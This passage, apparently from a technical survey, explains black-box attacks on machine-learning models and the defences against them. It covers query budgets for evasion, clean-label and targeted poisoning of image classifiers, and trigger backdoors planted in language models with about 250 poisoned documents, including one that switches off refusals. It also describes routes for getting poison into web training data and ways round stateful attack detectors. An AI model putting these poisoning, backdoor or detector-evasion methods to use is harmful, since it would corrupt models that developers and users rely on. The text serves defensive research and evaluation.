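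The bound also seems too loose to explain the test results. They used t = 0.99 and ε = 0.125, and the initial training set took 300 of the 500 queries. At ten candidates per round, the other 200 queries last 20 rounds, which lowers the left-hand side only from 0.125 to about 0.10. They give no values for κ and γ, but ordinary networks usually change their answers after much smaller changes than that. The 100% success rate is good experimental evidence for the method, but the guarantee probably doesn't cover these tests.

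### Which route costs less

An attacker needs queries to build a copy only once and can then use it to alter any number of inputs, while a direct attack needs new queries for each input. Suppose building the copy takes 6,400 queries, as in Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments, and half the inputs altered on it fool the target, so each success takes two more queries on average. Suppose also that a direct attack takes 1,000 queries per input and always works. One success then takes about 6,402 queries with the copy and 1,000 directly, while ten successes take about 6,420 and 10,000. The copy takes fewer queries in total from the seventh success onward.

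For large photographs, copying the target can take far more queries than attacking it directly. Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet copy used 1.3 million answers from its target. At Square Attack's average of 73 queries, that would be enough to attack almost 18,000 images. Using a public model instead of training a copy requires no queries, but the attacker then depends entirely on transfer. Query counts also leave out computing time, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out about hybrids, because training a copy on ImageNet takes a lot of computation. CAC trains copies repeatedly for each input and also uses nearly 500 queries.

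The kind of access an attacker has can matter more than the total number of queries. An attacker with a copy can do all the work in advance and needs only one attempt on the real system. A direct attack needs the target to keep answering while the attacker sends hundreds of variants of the same input, and an operator can look for that pattern. But a direct attack can succeed where transfer from a copy fails, including in targeted attacks, which transfer worst.

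An attacker who has a copy and can also query the target can try the copy first. Suppose they want to alter ten images. They use a public model as the copy to make the changes, then test each image on the target with one query, and five succeed. Attacking the other five directly at 1,000 queries each brings the total to 5,010 queries, about half the 10,000 needed to attack all ten directly.

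## Poisoning a model the attacker cannot see

In an evasion attack, the target model already exists, so the attacker can probe it, copy it and test altered inputs on it. A poisoning attacker alters the data a model will learn from, often before anyone has trained the model. With no model to query, the attacker has to build the copy from data they have collected themselves. They also need a way to get their examples into the training data, and they learn whether the attack worked only after the owner has trained the model.

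### Moving a threshold

A filter with one feature is enough to show the effect. Its owner trains it on ten benign items averaging 0 and ten malicious items averaging 4. Training calculates the two averages and places a threshold midway between them, at 2.0. The filter blocks everything above the threshold, including the attacker's item at 2.3.

The attacker now adds five items at 3, which the owner labels benign. The benign average rises to (10 × 0 + 5 × 3) / 15 = 1, the threshold moves to 2.5, and the unchanged item at 2.3 passes.

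An attacker who cannot see the owner's data can test this attack on a copy of the model. Suppose they collect ten similar items of each kind and estimate the averages as 0.2 and 3.8. The five added items move the copy's threshold from 2.0 to 2.47. The real threshold moves to 2.5, so the prediction is close enough for the attack to work.

A wrong guess about the labels is worse for the attacker. If the owner inspects the five items and labels them malicious, the malicious average falls to 3.67 and the threshold drops to 1.83, which makes the filter stricter. The attack also gets harder with more clean data. With 1,000 items in each class, five added items would move the threshold by less than 0.01, and the attacker would need 500 to reach 2.5.

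### The two-level problem

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, write the attacker's task as one optimisation inside another:

X_p* = argmin over X_p of L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ*(X_p)),

where θ*(X_p) = argmin over θ of L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; θ).

The attacker wants the model to misclassify the input x_t as y_adv. X_p is the poison, X_c is the clean data and Y is the training labels. The second line describes the owner's training, which finds the parameters θ* that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. The first line describes the attacker's search for poison that makes the trained model classify x_t as y_adv.

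Poisoning is harder than evasion because every change to the poison also changes θ. For the one-feature filter, the attacker can work out the new θ by recalculating an average. For a neural network, they would have to trace the effect of each altered pixel through the whole training run, which Huang and colleagues put at about 100,000 steps in their setting. Demontis and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their poisoning experiments by using simple classifiers.

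A black-box attacker who poisons training data is also targeting a model that is not yet final. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, point out that an evasion attacker faces an unknown but fixed decision boundary, whereas retraining on poisoned data moves the boundary unpredictably. The attacker also can't use queries to correct the plan. Even an attacker who knew the owner's data and network design would not know the random starting parameters or the order of the training examples.

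### What each kind of poisoning requires

| Kind | Effect | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model errs on many ordinary inputs | The task and roughly what the data look like | Enough training examples to shift the model as a whole |
| Targeted | The model errs on one or a few chosen inputs | Those inputs, in advance | Some training examples, but not the input at the time of use |
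| Backdoor | The model misbehaves when an input contains a trigger | The task, but not which inputs will later carry the trigger | Some training examples, and the trigger in later inputs |
| Clean-label | Any of the above | Which changes affect the model without changing the label a person would give | The content of training examples, but not their labels |

Clean-label poisoning overlaps with the other three because it describes a constraint on the method. For example, a spammer can fill spam with ordinary dictionary words, so that a filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. This availability attack uses clean labels, since the messages really are spam.

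Targeted poisoning is hard to notice because the model's overall accuracy barely changes, but the attacker has to know exactly what the target input will look like. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced one targeted attack that succeeded 92% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the target picture was replaced with its mirror image. This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a physical object, because the object will never look quite the same twice.

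### The FAIL framework

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, grade attackers on four scales: the features they know (F), the learning algorithm they know (A), the training examples or "instances" they have (I), and their leverage (L), meaning the features they can change. The first three resemble the way Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge. Leverage differs from these because an attacker may know about a feature but be unable to change it.

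They tested these scales with StingRay, a clean-label, targeted attack. The attacker picks training examples that already have the desired label and lie close to the target, then gives each a few of the target's features. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, for instance, the attacker adds some of the malicious app's permissions to benign apps. The attacker discards any altered example that lowers the copy's accuracy too much, and continues until the copy misclassifies the target.

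The table shows how often attacks worked on the real target. For this comparison, Suciu and colleagues left out the step that discards damaging examples. The image classifier was a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the malware detector was a linear support vector machine with 545,333 features.

| Attacker | Images | Android malware |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 70% | 50% |
| Some features hidden | 63% to 71% | 3% to 12% |
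| Different algorithm or settings | 65% to 67% | 33% to 35% |
| Only part of the training data | 68% | 27% |
| Partly or wholly different data | 62% to 69% | 21% to 29% |
| Only some features changeable | 70% to 78% | 12% to 32% |

Hiding features from the attacker was by far the best protection for the malware detector. When the attacker knew only a fifth of the features, 79% of the attacks succeeded on the attacker's copy of the model, but only 3% worked on the target. A poisoning attacker who cannot query the target would not discover this difference until it was too late to change the poison.

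The image results look much better for the attacker, but they assume the attacker has some control over how the owner composes training batches. Suciu and colleagues updated an already trained network with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisoned, rather than hiding a few poisoned images among 50,000 clean ones. Under those conditions, an average of 16 poisoned images was enough. The malware attack is closer to ordinary poisoning, because the owner trained the detector from scratch on the mixed data. It added 77 apps on average, and at most 425, or 0.5% of the training set.

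Suciu and colleagues also found evasion harder under this framework than some earlier work had suggested. A targeted attack that changes a few pixels of a digit succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 3% to 20% of the time when the attacker's copy lacked some of the features, had a different architecture or was trained on different data. This contradicts Papernot and colleagues' conclusion that the copy's architecture matters little, although the results may not carry over to untargeted attacks that are allowed to make larger changes.

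In two further tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but success still depended heavily on how many features they could influence. One target predicted which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. The attacker could post misleading tweets but could not add vulnerabilities to the database or edit its other entries, and succeeded only 6% of the time. The other target predicted data breaches at companies. The attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence few of the features and 63% when they could influence more.

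Suciu and colleagues also checked whether poisoned apps would receive the labels the attacker needs. They built altered versions of Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file. VirusTotal still labeled the originals of 11,847 altered apps benign, and it gave 10,536 of those altered apps (89%) the same label.

### Surrounding the target

Early clean-label attacks on neural networks used feature collision. For example, the attacker alters a picture of a hook until the network represents it internally in almost the same way as the target picture of a fish. A person still sees a hook and labels it correctly. The owner's model then learns to associate that representation with the label "hook", and so misclassifies the fish.

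Placing a poison on top of the target transfers badly because two pictures that the copy represents almost identically may have very different representations in the owner's network. Zhu and colleagues therefore place several poisons around the target. If a linear classifier assigns a set of points to one class, it must assign every point between them to the same class, so the target only has to lie somewhere inside the region the poisons enclose, called a convex polytope.

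In the one-feature case, any threshold that lets through items at 1.9 and 2.7 must also let through an item at 2.3. But this guarantee depends on the model fitting the poisons. If the attacker added one benign-labelled item at 1.9 and another at 2.7, the midpoint filter's threshold would rise only to 2.19, and the filter would still block the item at 2.3. Neural networks usually fit their training data much more closely, so the method suits them.

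To make the poisons transfer, Zhu and colleagues surround the target with them in several copies of the model at once. They assume that the attacker can collect data similar to the owner's but cannot see the owner's model or its outputs. They report success rates above 50% with 1% of the training data poisoned. A later version, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), aims to put the target near the centre of the polytope formed by the poisons, and claims about 50% higher success on some models.

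### Training from scratch

These attacks work best when the owner starts from an existing network and retrains only part of it, because the internal representation then stays nearly the same. Huang and colleagues set out to poison networks trained from scratch. They calculate how the poison affects the target's classification after two more training steps, rather than tracing the whole training run. They repeat this on 24 copies of a network at different stages of training and average the results, so that the poison has a similar effect throughout the owner's training run. They occasionally restart copies with new random parameters.

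They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures, and trained new networks on the result. The networks gave the chosen picture the chosen wrong class 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network's design and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. Success also depended on which copy was used to make the poisons. Poisons made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on two other designs, but poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20.

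For a stricter black-box test, Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains image classifiers without revealing how. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded just over 15% of the time across 20 models. Twenty models is a small sample. The researchers also supplied the whole training set, so the experiment did not test whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't know the rest of the data.

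Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approach. If the attacker could add the target picture to the training data with the wrong label, training on it would push the model's parameters in a certain direction. They cannot do that when someone else assigns the labels, but they can alter correctly labelled pictures until training on those pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction. They minimise

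1 − cos( ∇_θ L(x_t, y_adv), Σᵢ ∇_θ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) ),

where xᵢ + Δᵢ is an altered training picture and yᵢ its correct label. This is the same cosine that measures alignment in evasion, except that both gradients are now with respect to the parameters. The calculation needs one trained copy and the pictures being poisoned, so an attacker can use a public model and need not have the rest of the training set.

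Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet, or roughly 650 pictures, made the attack succeed 80% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. No colour value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for Huang and colleagues' method. The attacker knew the network's design, so the 80% is not a black-box rate. On Google's AutoML, with 0.1% of the data poisoned and a much larger change of up to 32 steps, the trained model ranked the attacker's chosen class first in one of five runs, all using the same target picture.

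As in evasion, the attacker has to account for how the pictures will be processed. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the owner randomly shifted and flipped the training pictures, a routine step in training. It recovered to 91.25% when the attacker simulated those changes while preparing the poison.

### Lower success under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared six attacks under the same rules. For each attack they ran 100 trials with randomly chosen targets, poisoned 1% of the data and changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In the retraining tests, the owner took a network trained on other images and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The first column of the table shows the results for the attacks they tried to reproduce in their original settings.

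| Attack | Original setting | Retraining, known network | Retraining, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

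No attack reached a 10% success rate against an unknown network in the retraining test. Several original experiments used unusual networks, left out random shifts and flips, or tested a single pair of classes. Some supposedly clean-label pictures also contained obvious distortions. The cat in one altered picture was no longer recognisable, so a person labelling it might well have given it another label or thrown it out.

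The 26% for Witches' Brew is an average over three network designs. In their own run of this test, Geiping and colleagues succeeded 45% of the time on the design they had used for their copy, 36% on a similar design and 8% on VGG11. Using six copies, two of each design, raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%, but two of those copies were VGG11 themselves, and a real attacker could not be sure of including the right design.

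Tom Goldstein co-wrote both the benchmark and three of the attacks it tests, so it is not fully independent. This hardly weakens the low results, since he had no obvious reason to make his own attacks look bad. The benchmark omits MetaPoison, but Geiping and colleagues retested that attack with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and measured success rates of 35% and 42.5% on two designs, near or below the bottom of the range Huang and colleagues had reported.

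Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the percentage of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. When they held it at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates varied with no consistent trend.

### Poisoning a language model without a copy

The image attacks need a copy because the attacker has to teach the model something that the correct labels contradict. Language models don't have this protection during pretraining, when they learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text. The text that comes next serves as the label, so whoever writes a document supplies both the input and its label. An attacker who wants a trigger phrase to produce a certain response can write documents in which that response follows the phrase, without needing gradients, queries or a copy of the model.

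Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents it takes to poison a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens. A poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

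The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents and on none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This differs from the one-feature filter, where the same five items lose their effect as the clean data grow because every clean benign item pulls the average back. Part of the explanation is probably that a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so little of the clean data teaches the model to respond to it differently. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

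They found the same pattern in smaller experiments. How well a trigger worked at making a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to a backdoor that switched off refusals.

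The result has several limits, most of which Souly and colleagues acknowledge. Gibberish output is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers, and more complex behaviour may take more poisoned documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model receives. In the German-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Because they tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, the minimum number needed could still vary between models, within the range from 100 to 250. "Near-constant" fairly describes the evidence up to 13 billion parameters, but extending it to much larger models is a guess.

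*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of pretraining poisoning looked only at the text that chatbots produce. It examines whether poisoned pretraining data can still make an AI agent carry out the attacker's chosen action after all the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents does not indicate how many poisoned documents that would take.

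*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes the effect of poisoning in terms of the poison rate and finds that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. Its experiments used gibberish and an unwanted switch to French.

### Getting into the training data

All these experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Souly and colleagues inserted their documents directly, at random positions. A real attacker would have to publish such documents somewhere and hope that a developer collects and keeps them.

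There is some evidence that this is possible for text from the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. This implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of Dolma's tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives a much smaller share, 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus, even allowing for Wikipedia's longer articles and the different corpora. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus, a small source could still supply enough of them.

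*Computational Propaganda* looks instead at the ordinary web pages that make up most training data. Its analysis, called HALFLIFE, tracks whether planted text survives crawling, extraction and filtering to reach the final dataset, and the paper concludes that poisoning by this route is possible. Filters probably remove pages of random tokens more easily than fluent prose, so the documents that worked in the 2025 experiments may be among the least likely to reach a real training set.

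An attacker trying to get past such filters may still find a copy of the model useful. Bouaziz and colleagues used a model's gradients to prepare training text that teaches a response to a secret prompt. The prompt never appears in the text, so a developer who searched the corpus for it would not find it.

Fine-tuning data are a smaller target and often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues consider this possible but note that researchers have studied its feasibility much less than that of poisoning web data.

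## Defences at each step

An attacker who probes a model, copies it and transfers an attack needs every step to work, so a defender can try to block any one step. Each defence also affects legitimate users. Some get vaguer or less accurate answers, and others accidentally trigger attack detection.

### Limiting queries

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries each customer can make. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, a full Boundary Attack of 1.2 million queries would take more than three years, while the 6,400 queries in Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments would take about a week. Square Attack, which needed 73 queries on average against a ResNet-50, would finish on the first day. A limit low enough to stop it would also block a customer with a hundred photographs to sort. An attacker who works from a public model needs to send only the finished input, so a limit hardly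 affects them.

Owners can also make their models harder to copy. Papernot and colleagues suggest using larger inputs or more complex models, which took more queries to copy in their experiments. Keeping the model's design secret doesn't affect honest users, and it may help more than Papernot and colleagues' tests of architecture suggested. In *PRADA* (2018), a study of model copying and how to detect it, researchers trained digit classifiers of five designs and attacked each using copies built with each of the five designs. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, untargeted attacks transferred less often than when the designs matched, with the rate falling by as much as 85%.

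### Rounding, hiding and altering scores

When the small filter returns its confidence, an attacker can calculate its parameters from three queries. If the owner rounds each confidence to two decimals, the answers become 0.05, 0.27 and 0.12. The attacker then gets a constant of −2.94 and weights of 1.95 and 0.95, which are still close to the true values of −3, 2 and 1.

Rounding the scores does little to stop attackers from training a copy either. *ES Attack* (2020), which describes a way to copy networks without any real data, reports the accuracy of copies trained on full scores, rounded scores and only the highest few scores.

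| Target's task | Full scores | Rounded scores | Highest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding never lowered the copy's accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Returning only the highest scores lowered its accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10, but on both handwriting tasks the copy was slightly more accurate with this defence than without it, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

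The owner can go further and return only labels. In the *PRADA* experiments, this lowered a copy's agreement with the target by at most three percentage points, but it had a larger effect on how often attacks built on the copy also worked on the target. With 50 seed images per class, the success rate fell from 65% to 48% for untargeted attacks on digits and from 35% to 25% for targeted attacks on traffic signs. Untargeted attacks on the signs still worked more than 90% of the time. The attacks could change each pixel by a quarter of its range, which is a generous budget.

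Hiding confidence scores hinders an attacker who has no copy of the model much more than one who has a copy. Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack needed more than 200 times as many queries with labels alone as with full scores. Hiding the scores also makes the model less useful to customers who rely on them to decide which cases a person should check.

Some owners add deliberate errors to the scores they return. Errors that never change the top class affect neither honest users who need only the label nor attackers who ignore the scores. *D-ADD* (2025) therefore rates this defence as giving almost no protection against label-only copying. Misleading such an attacker would take wrong labels, which honest users would receive too. *PRADA* suggests giving false answers, such as the second most likely class, only to customers whom a detector has already flagged.

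### Comparing successive queries

Detectors look for relationships between queries that honest customers rarely produce. In Papernot and colleagues' training loop, each new query is an earlier one with every pixel changed by a step of the same size. For a digit of 784 pixels and a step of 0.1, the new image is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, or slightly less if some pixels have reached their limit. Distances between ordinary digits vary and form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so a long run of distances near 2.8 appears as a spike.

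The PRADA detector measures how far each query lies from the nearest earlier query with the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances from one customer, it applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a number W between 0 and 1. W is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve, and the detector raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold the owner has chosen.

The defence detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs, almost as soon as the attacker moved on from the seed images. At that point the copy agreed with the target on about 40% of digits and 5% of signs. The false-alarm rate, counted per batch of 50 queries, was zero on digits and at most 0.6% on signs. At 0.6%, a customer who sends 6,000 pictures would set off 0.7 false alarms on average.

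One of the four copying attacks tested went undetected on traffic signs at two of the three thresholds. The strictest threshold detected it but also produced many false alarms on legitimate sequences of queries in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The reported false-alarm rate of 0.1% at that threshold excludes those sequences.

PRADA also works poorly against attackers who send natural pictures, as in Knockoff Nets, because their queries are not artificially spaced. In the *ES Attack* experiments, PRADA flagged none of 300,000 generated images.

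*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that looks for the near-identical pictures sent in a direct attack. It works in three stages.

1. The detector rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the picture and converts the contents of each window into a code, using a secret ingredient that the attacker doesn't know. It keeps 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint.
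3. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from all customers and flags the new query if more than 25 codes match any one of them.

In tests of five attacks on four image classifiers, the detector detected every attack before it succeeded. It flagged at least 95% of the queries in each attack except the Boundary Attack, where it flagged 62% to 95%. When the owner refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

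The designers of a rival detector also tested an earlier one, Stateful Detection (2019), on CIFAR-10. It detected every attack but flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, because it was designed to clear its memory after each alarm, on the assumption that the owner would ban the account. When the owner only refused the flagged queries, a response Stateful Detection was not built for, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

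How the owner responds to flagged queries matters a great deal to honest users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary pictures, the upper limit reported for Blacklight, and a customer sends 6,000 of them. If the owner refuses flagged queries, the customer loses about six answers. If the owner bans the account at the first alarm, the customer has a 99.8% chance of losing the service. PRADA also reduces customers' privacy because it has to store many of their earlier pictures, whereas Blacklight stores only codes.

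Security cameras cause the same difficulty as the car, because consecutive frames look almost alike. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore add a second check, which examines how the target's confidence changes over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence follows a pattern that Lee, Fang and Chang do not expect from ordinary footage.

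| Detector | Attacks tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Papernot and colleagues' copying attack | After 120 queries (digits) or 430 (signs) | 0% to 0.6% of 50-query batches |
| Blacklight | Five direct attacks | All, after 2 to 48 queries on average | Under 0.1% of queries |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | Four direct attacks | Up to 100% | At most 6% of query sequences |

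The last column uses three different units, so it can't be used to rank the detectors. Lee and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 42% for another recent detector in their own test, which shows how much the rate depends on the traffic from honest users. Attackers have defeated some published detectors by adapting to them, including detectors whose designers had tested them against adaptive attackers.

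### Why hiding the gradient fails

These detectors can do little against an attacker who prepares an input on a public model and sends it once, so the target itself has to resist the input. Many early defences relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient unreliable without moving the decision boundary.

If the owner of the small filter replaces its score with 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass", the output becomes flat around the blocked item (1.5, 0.5). Its gradient there is zero, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. But the filter still makes the same decisions, and a copy trained on them will have a smooth score and weights in roughly the right ratio. Lowering both features by 0.2 still gets the item through.

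Papernot and colleagues found the same with defensive distillation, in which a developer trains a second network on the softened confidences of a first. (Copying someone else's language model is also called distillation, but it has a different purpose.) They trained distilled digit classifiers with three degrees of softening. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to these classifiers, but it succeeded at all three degrees when they used a substitute. They think distillation flattens the target's loss around its training examples, while the undistilled substitute keeps a usable gradient. According to NIST (2025), Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence with full access to the model.

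### Adversarial training

NIST names only three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up under stronger attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. In adversarial training, the developer looks for parameters that work well on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no feature changing by more than ε.

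In practice, the developer keeps attacking the unfinished model and training it on the results.

Retraining the small filter can stop an attack, but it can also block honest items. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can lower any score by 0.6, so the blocked item, which scores 0.5, gets through. If retraining moves the constant from −3 to −2.8, the item scores 0.7 and the same attack lowers its score only to 0.1, so it stays blocked. But an honest item at (1.2, 0.5), which used to pass with a score of −0.1, now scores 0.1 and is blocked too. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can still get the first item through by lowering its score by 0.9.

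Papernot and colleagues measured this limit on digit classifiers. The table shows how often their attacks succeeded when computed on the target and on a substitute.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Worked out on the target | Worked out on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

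After training with ε = 0.15, the attacker did better with a substitute than with the target's own gradient. This is a sign of gradient masking, since full access should never make an attack weaker. Training at 0.3 cut the attack's success rate at that strength to 1.31%, and Papernot and colleagues conclude that robustness to larger changes prevents the black-box attack. I think that is too strong, because a tenth of the attacks still worked at 0.4. They also used the same one-step method for training and attack, so the 1.31% doesn't show how well the model would resist a multi-step attack.

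A cruder version of the defence failed. Google's training service could not generate new adversarial examples during training, so the team uploaded a large number in advance. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits. It also misclassified every adversarial digit crafted after six rounds of substitute training.

A developer can also train a model on adversarial examples made using public models. This keeps the model from learning to resist only attacks made against itself, and an attacker who makes no queries is likely to start from the same public models. The defended targets in Dong and colleagues' tests were trained this way.

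### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that small changes to a given input will not change the answer. The model's owner adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy version and returns the most common answer. The guarantee holds if one answer wins clearly, because the noisy versions of the original and altered inputs largely overlap.

For two classes, the answer stays the same for any change whose Euclidean length is below

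R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy versions that get the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.3, the small filter blocks about 77% of the noisy versions of the blocked item, so R is 0.3 × 0.745, or 0.22, which is exactly the item's distance from the boundary. Nobody can calculate this distance directly for a large neural network, but the owner can estimate p by sampling and calculate R for the smoothed model.

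The guarantee from randomized smoothing holds however the attacker found the change to the input, so it covers both transfer and direct attacks. The method makes the model slower and less accurate for honest users, because each answer takes many runs and the added noise hides detail. NIST notes that it works on networks as large as those used for ImageNet but certifies only some inputs. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that no permitted change can alter an answer, is harder to scale to large networks.

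### Training settings that help against one attack and hurt against another

The settings a developer chooses for ordinary training also affect robustness. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (November 2025), Zimmer and Karame varied the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, using transfer from ten copies and, separately, Square Attack with 500 queries. The table shows the accuracy of a single classifier. The figures in the last two rows come from the reported differences between those defences and the tuned model.

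| Training or defence | Unaltered images | Under transfer | Under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Settings tuned against both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| JPEG compression of each image | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

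Lowering the learning rate makes the model less smooth. Its gradients then match those of the attacker's copies less closely, so fewer attacks transfer. However, an attacker who can query the model finds a harmful change closer to the original image. Under Demontis and colleagues' formula, a less smooth model with larger gradients should be easier to fool from any copy, but the poorer match between gradients apparently outweighed this effect.

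Zimmer and Karame partly avoided the trade-off by splitting the training data among several networks and averaging their outputs. With five networks and tuned settings, accuracy was 87% on unaltered images, 62% under transfer attacks and 44% under query attacks. Their method needs much less computation than adversarial training, which they say can take 40 hours on a graphics processor for one model, but it protects much less against query attacks. Adversarial training also affects honest users, raising the error rate on unaltered images from 5% with the default settings to 14%.

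### Keeping poison out of the training data

The defences described so far assume that the training data are sound. NIST recommends protecting the data with access controls and provenance records, which show where each item came from and whether anyone has changed it since. A developer cannot tell from these records whether an item was already poisoned when its publisher released it. Accepting only known publishers avoids some of that risk but also excludes legitimate material from everyone else.

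Filtering, or sanitisation, removes suspicious examples before training. In the one-feature filter, five items at 3 labelled benign moved the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5. If the ten clean benign items all lie close to 0, the owner can return the threshold to about 2.0 by discarding the five benign-labelled items farthest from the average. But on clean data, the same rule would discard half of the benign examples, starting with the most unusual.

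Another filter rejects an example if adding it to the training data lowers the model's accuracy. This works best against availability attacks, which owners can also notice by monitoring accuracy. It is less useful against targeted attacks such as StingRay, which avoid examples that would lower accuracy too much. NIST likewise finds that sanitisation is more effective when the attacker controls a large part of the data than when only a small part is poisoned.

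Robust training limits the influence of any poisoned examples that get through. For example, the owner can ignore the training examples with the largest losses, or train several models and let them vote. If each model learns from a separate part of the data, one poisoned example can change at most one vote. Suppose 15 models vote 12 to 3 to block an item. Four poisoned examples can change the result to no worse than 8 to 7, so the item stays blocked. However, each model trains on only a fifteenth of the data and is likely to be less accurate.

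This kind of guarantee becomes impractical for large language models. Souly and colleagues' attack used 250 poisoned documents, and a majority vote would need more than 500 separately trained models to withstand that many changed votes, even if all the models agreed at first. Developers can also look for a backdoor in a finished model by trying to reconstruct its trigger, then remove it by pruning or retraining. But many reconstruction methods assume that the trigger always appears in the same place.

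### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence can pass every standard test and still fail against an attack designed for it. NIST cites three studies that broke many published defences. In one, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and in another, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 defences. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its secret keys and the outcome of its random choices. The tester should adapt the attack to the defence, for instance by replacing a misleading gradient with an approximation, and should also report accuracy on unaltered inputs.

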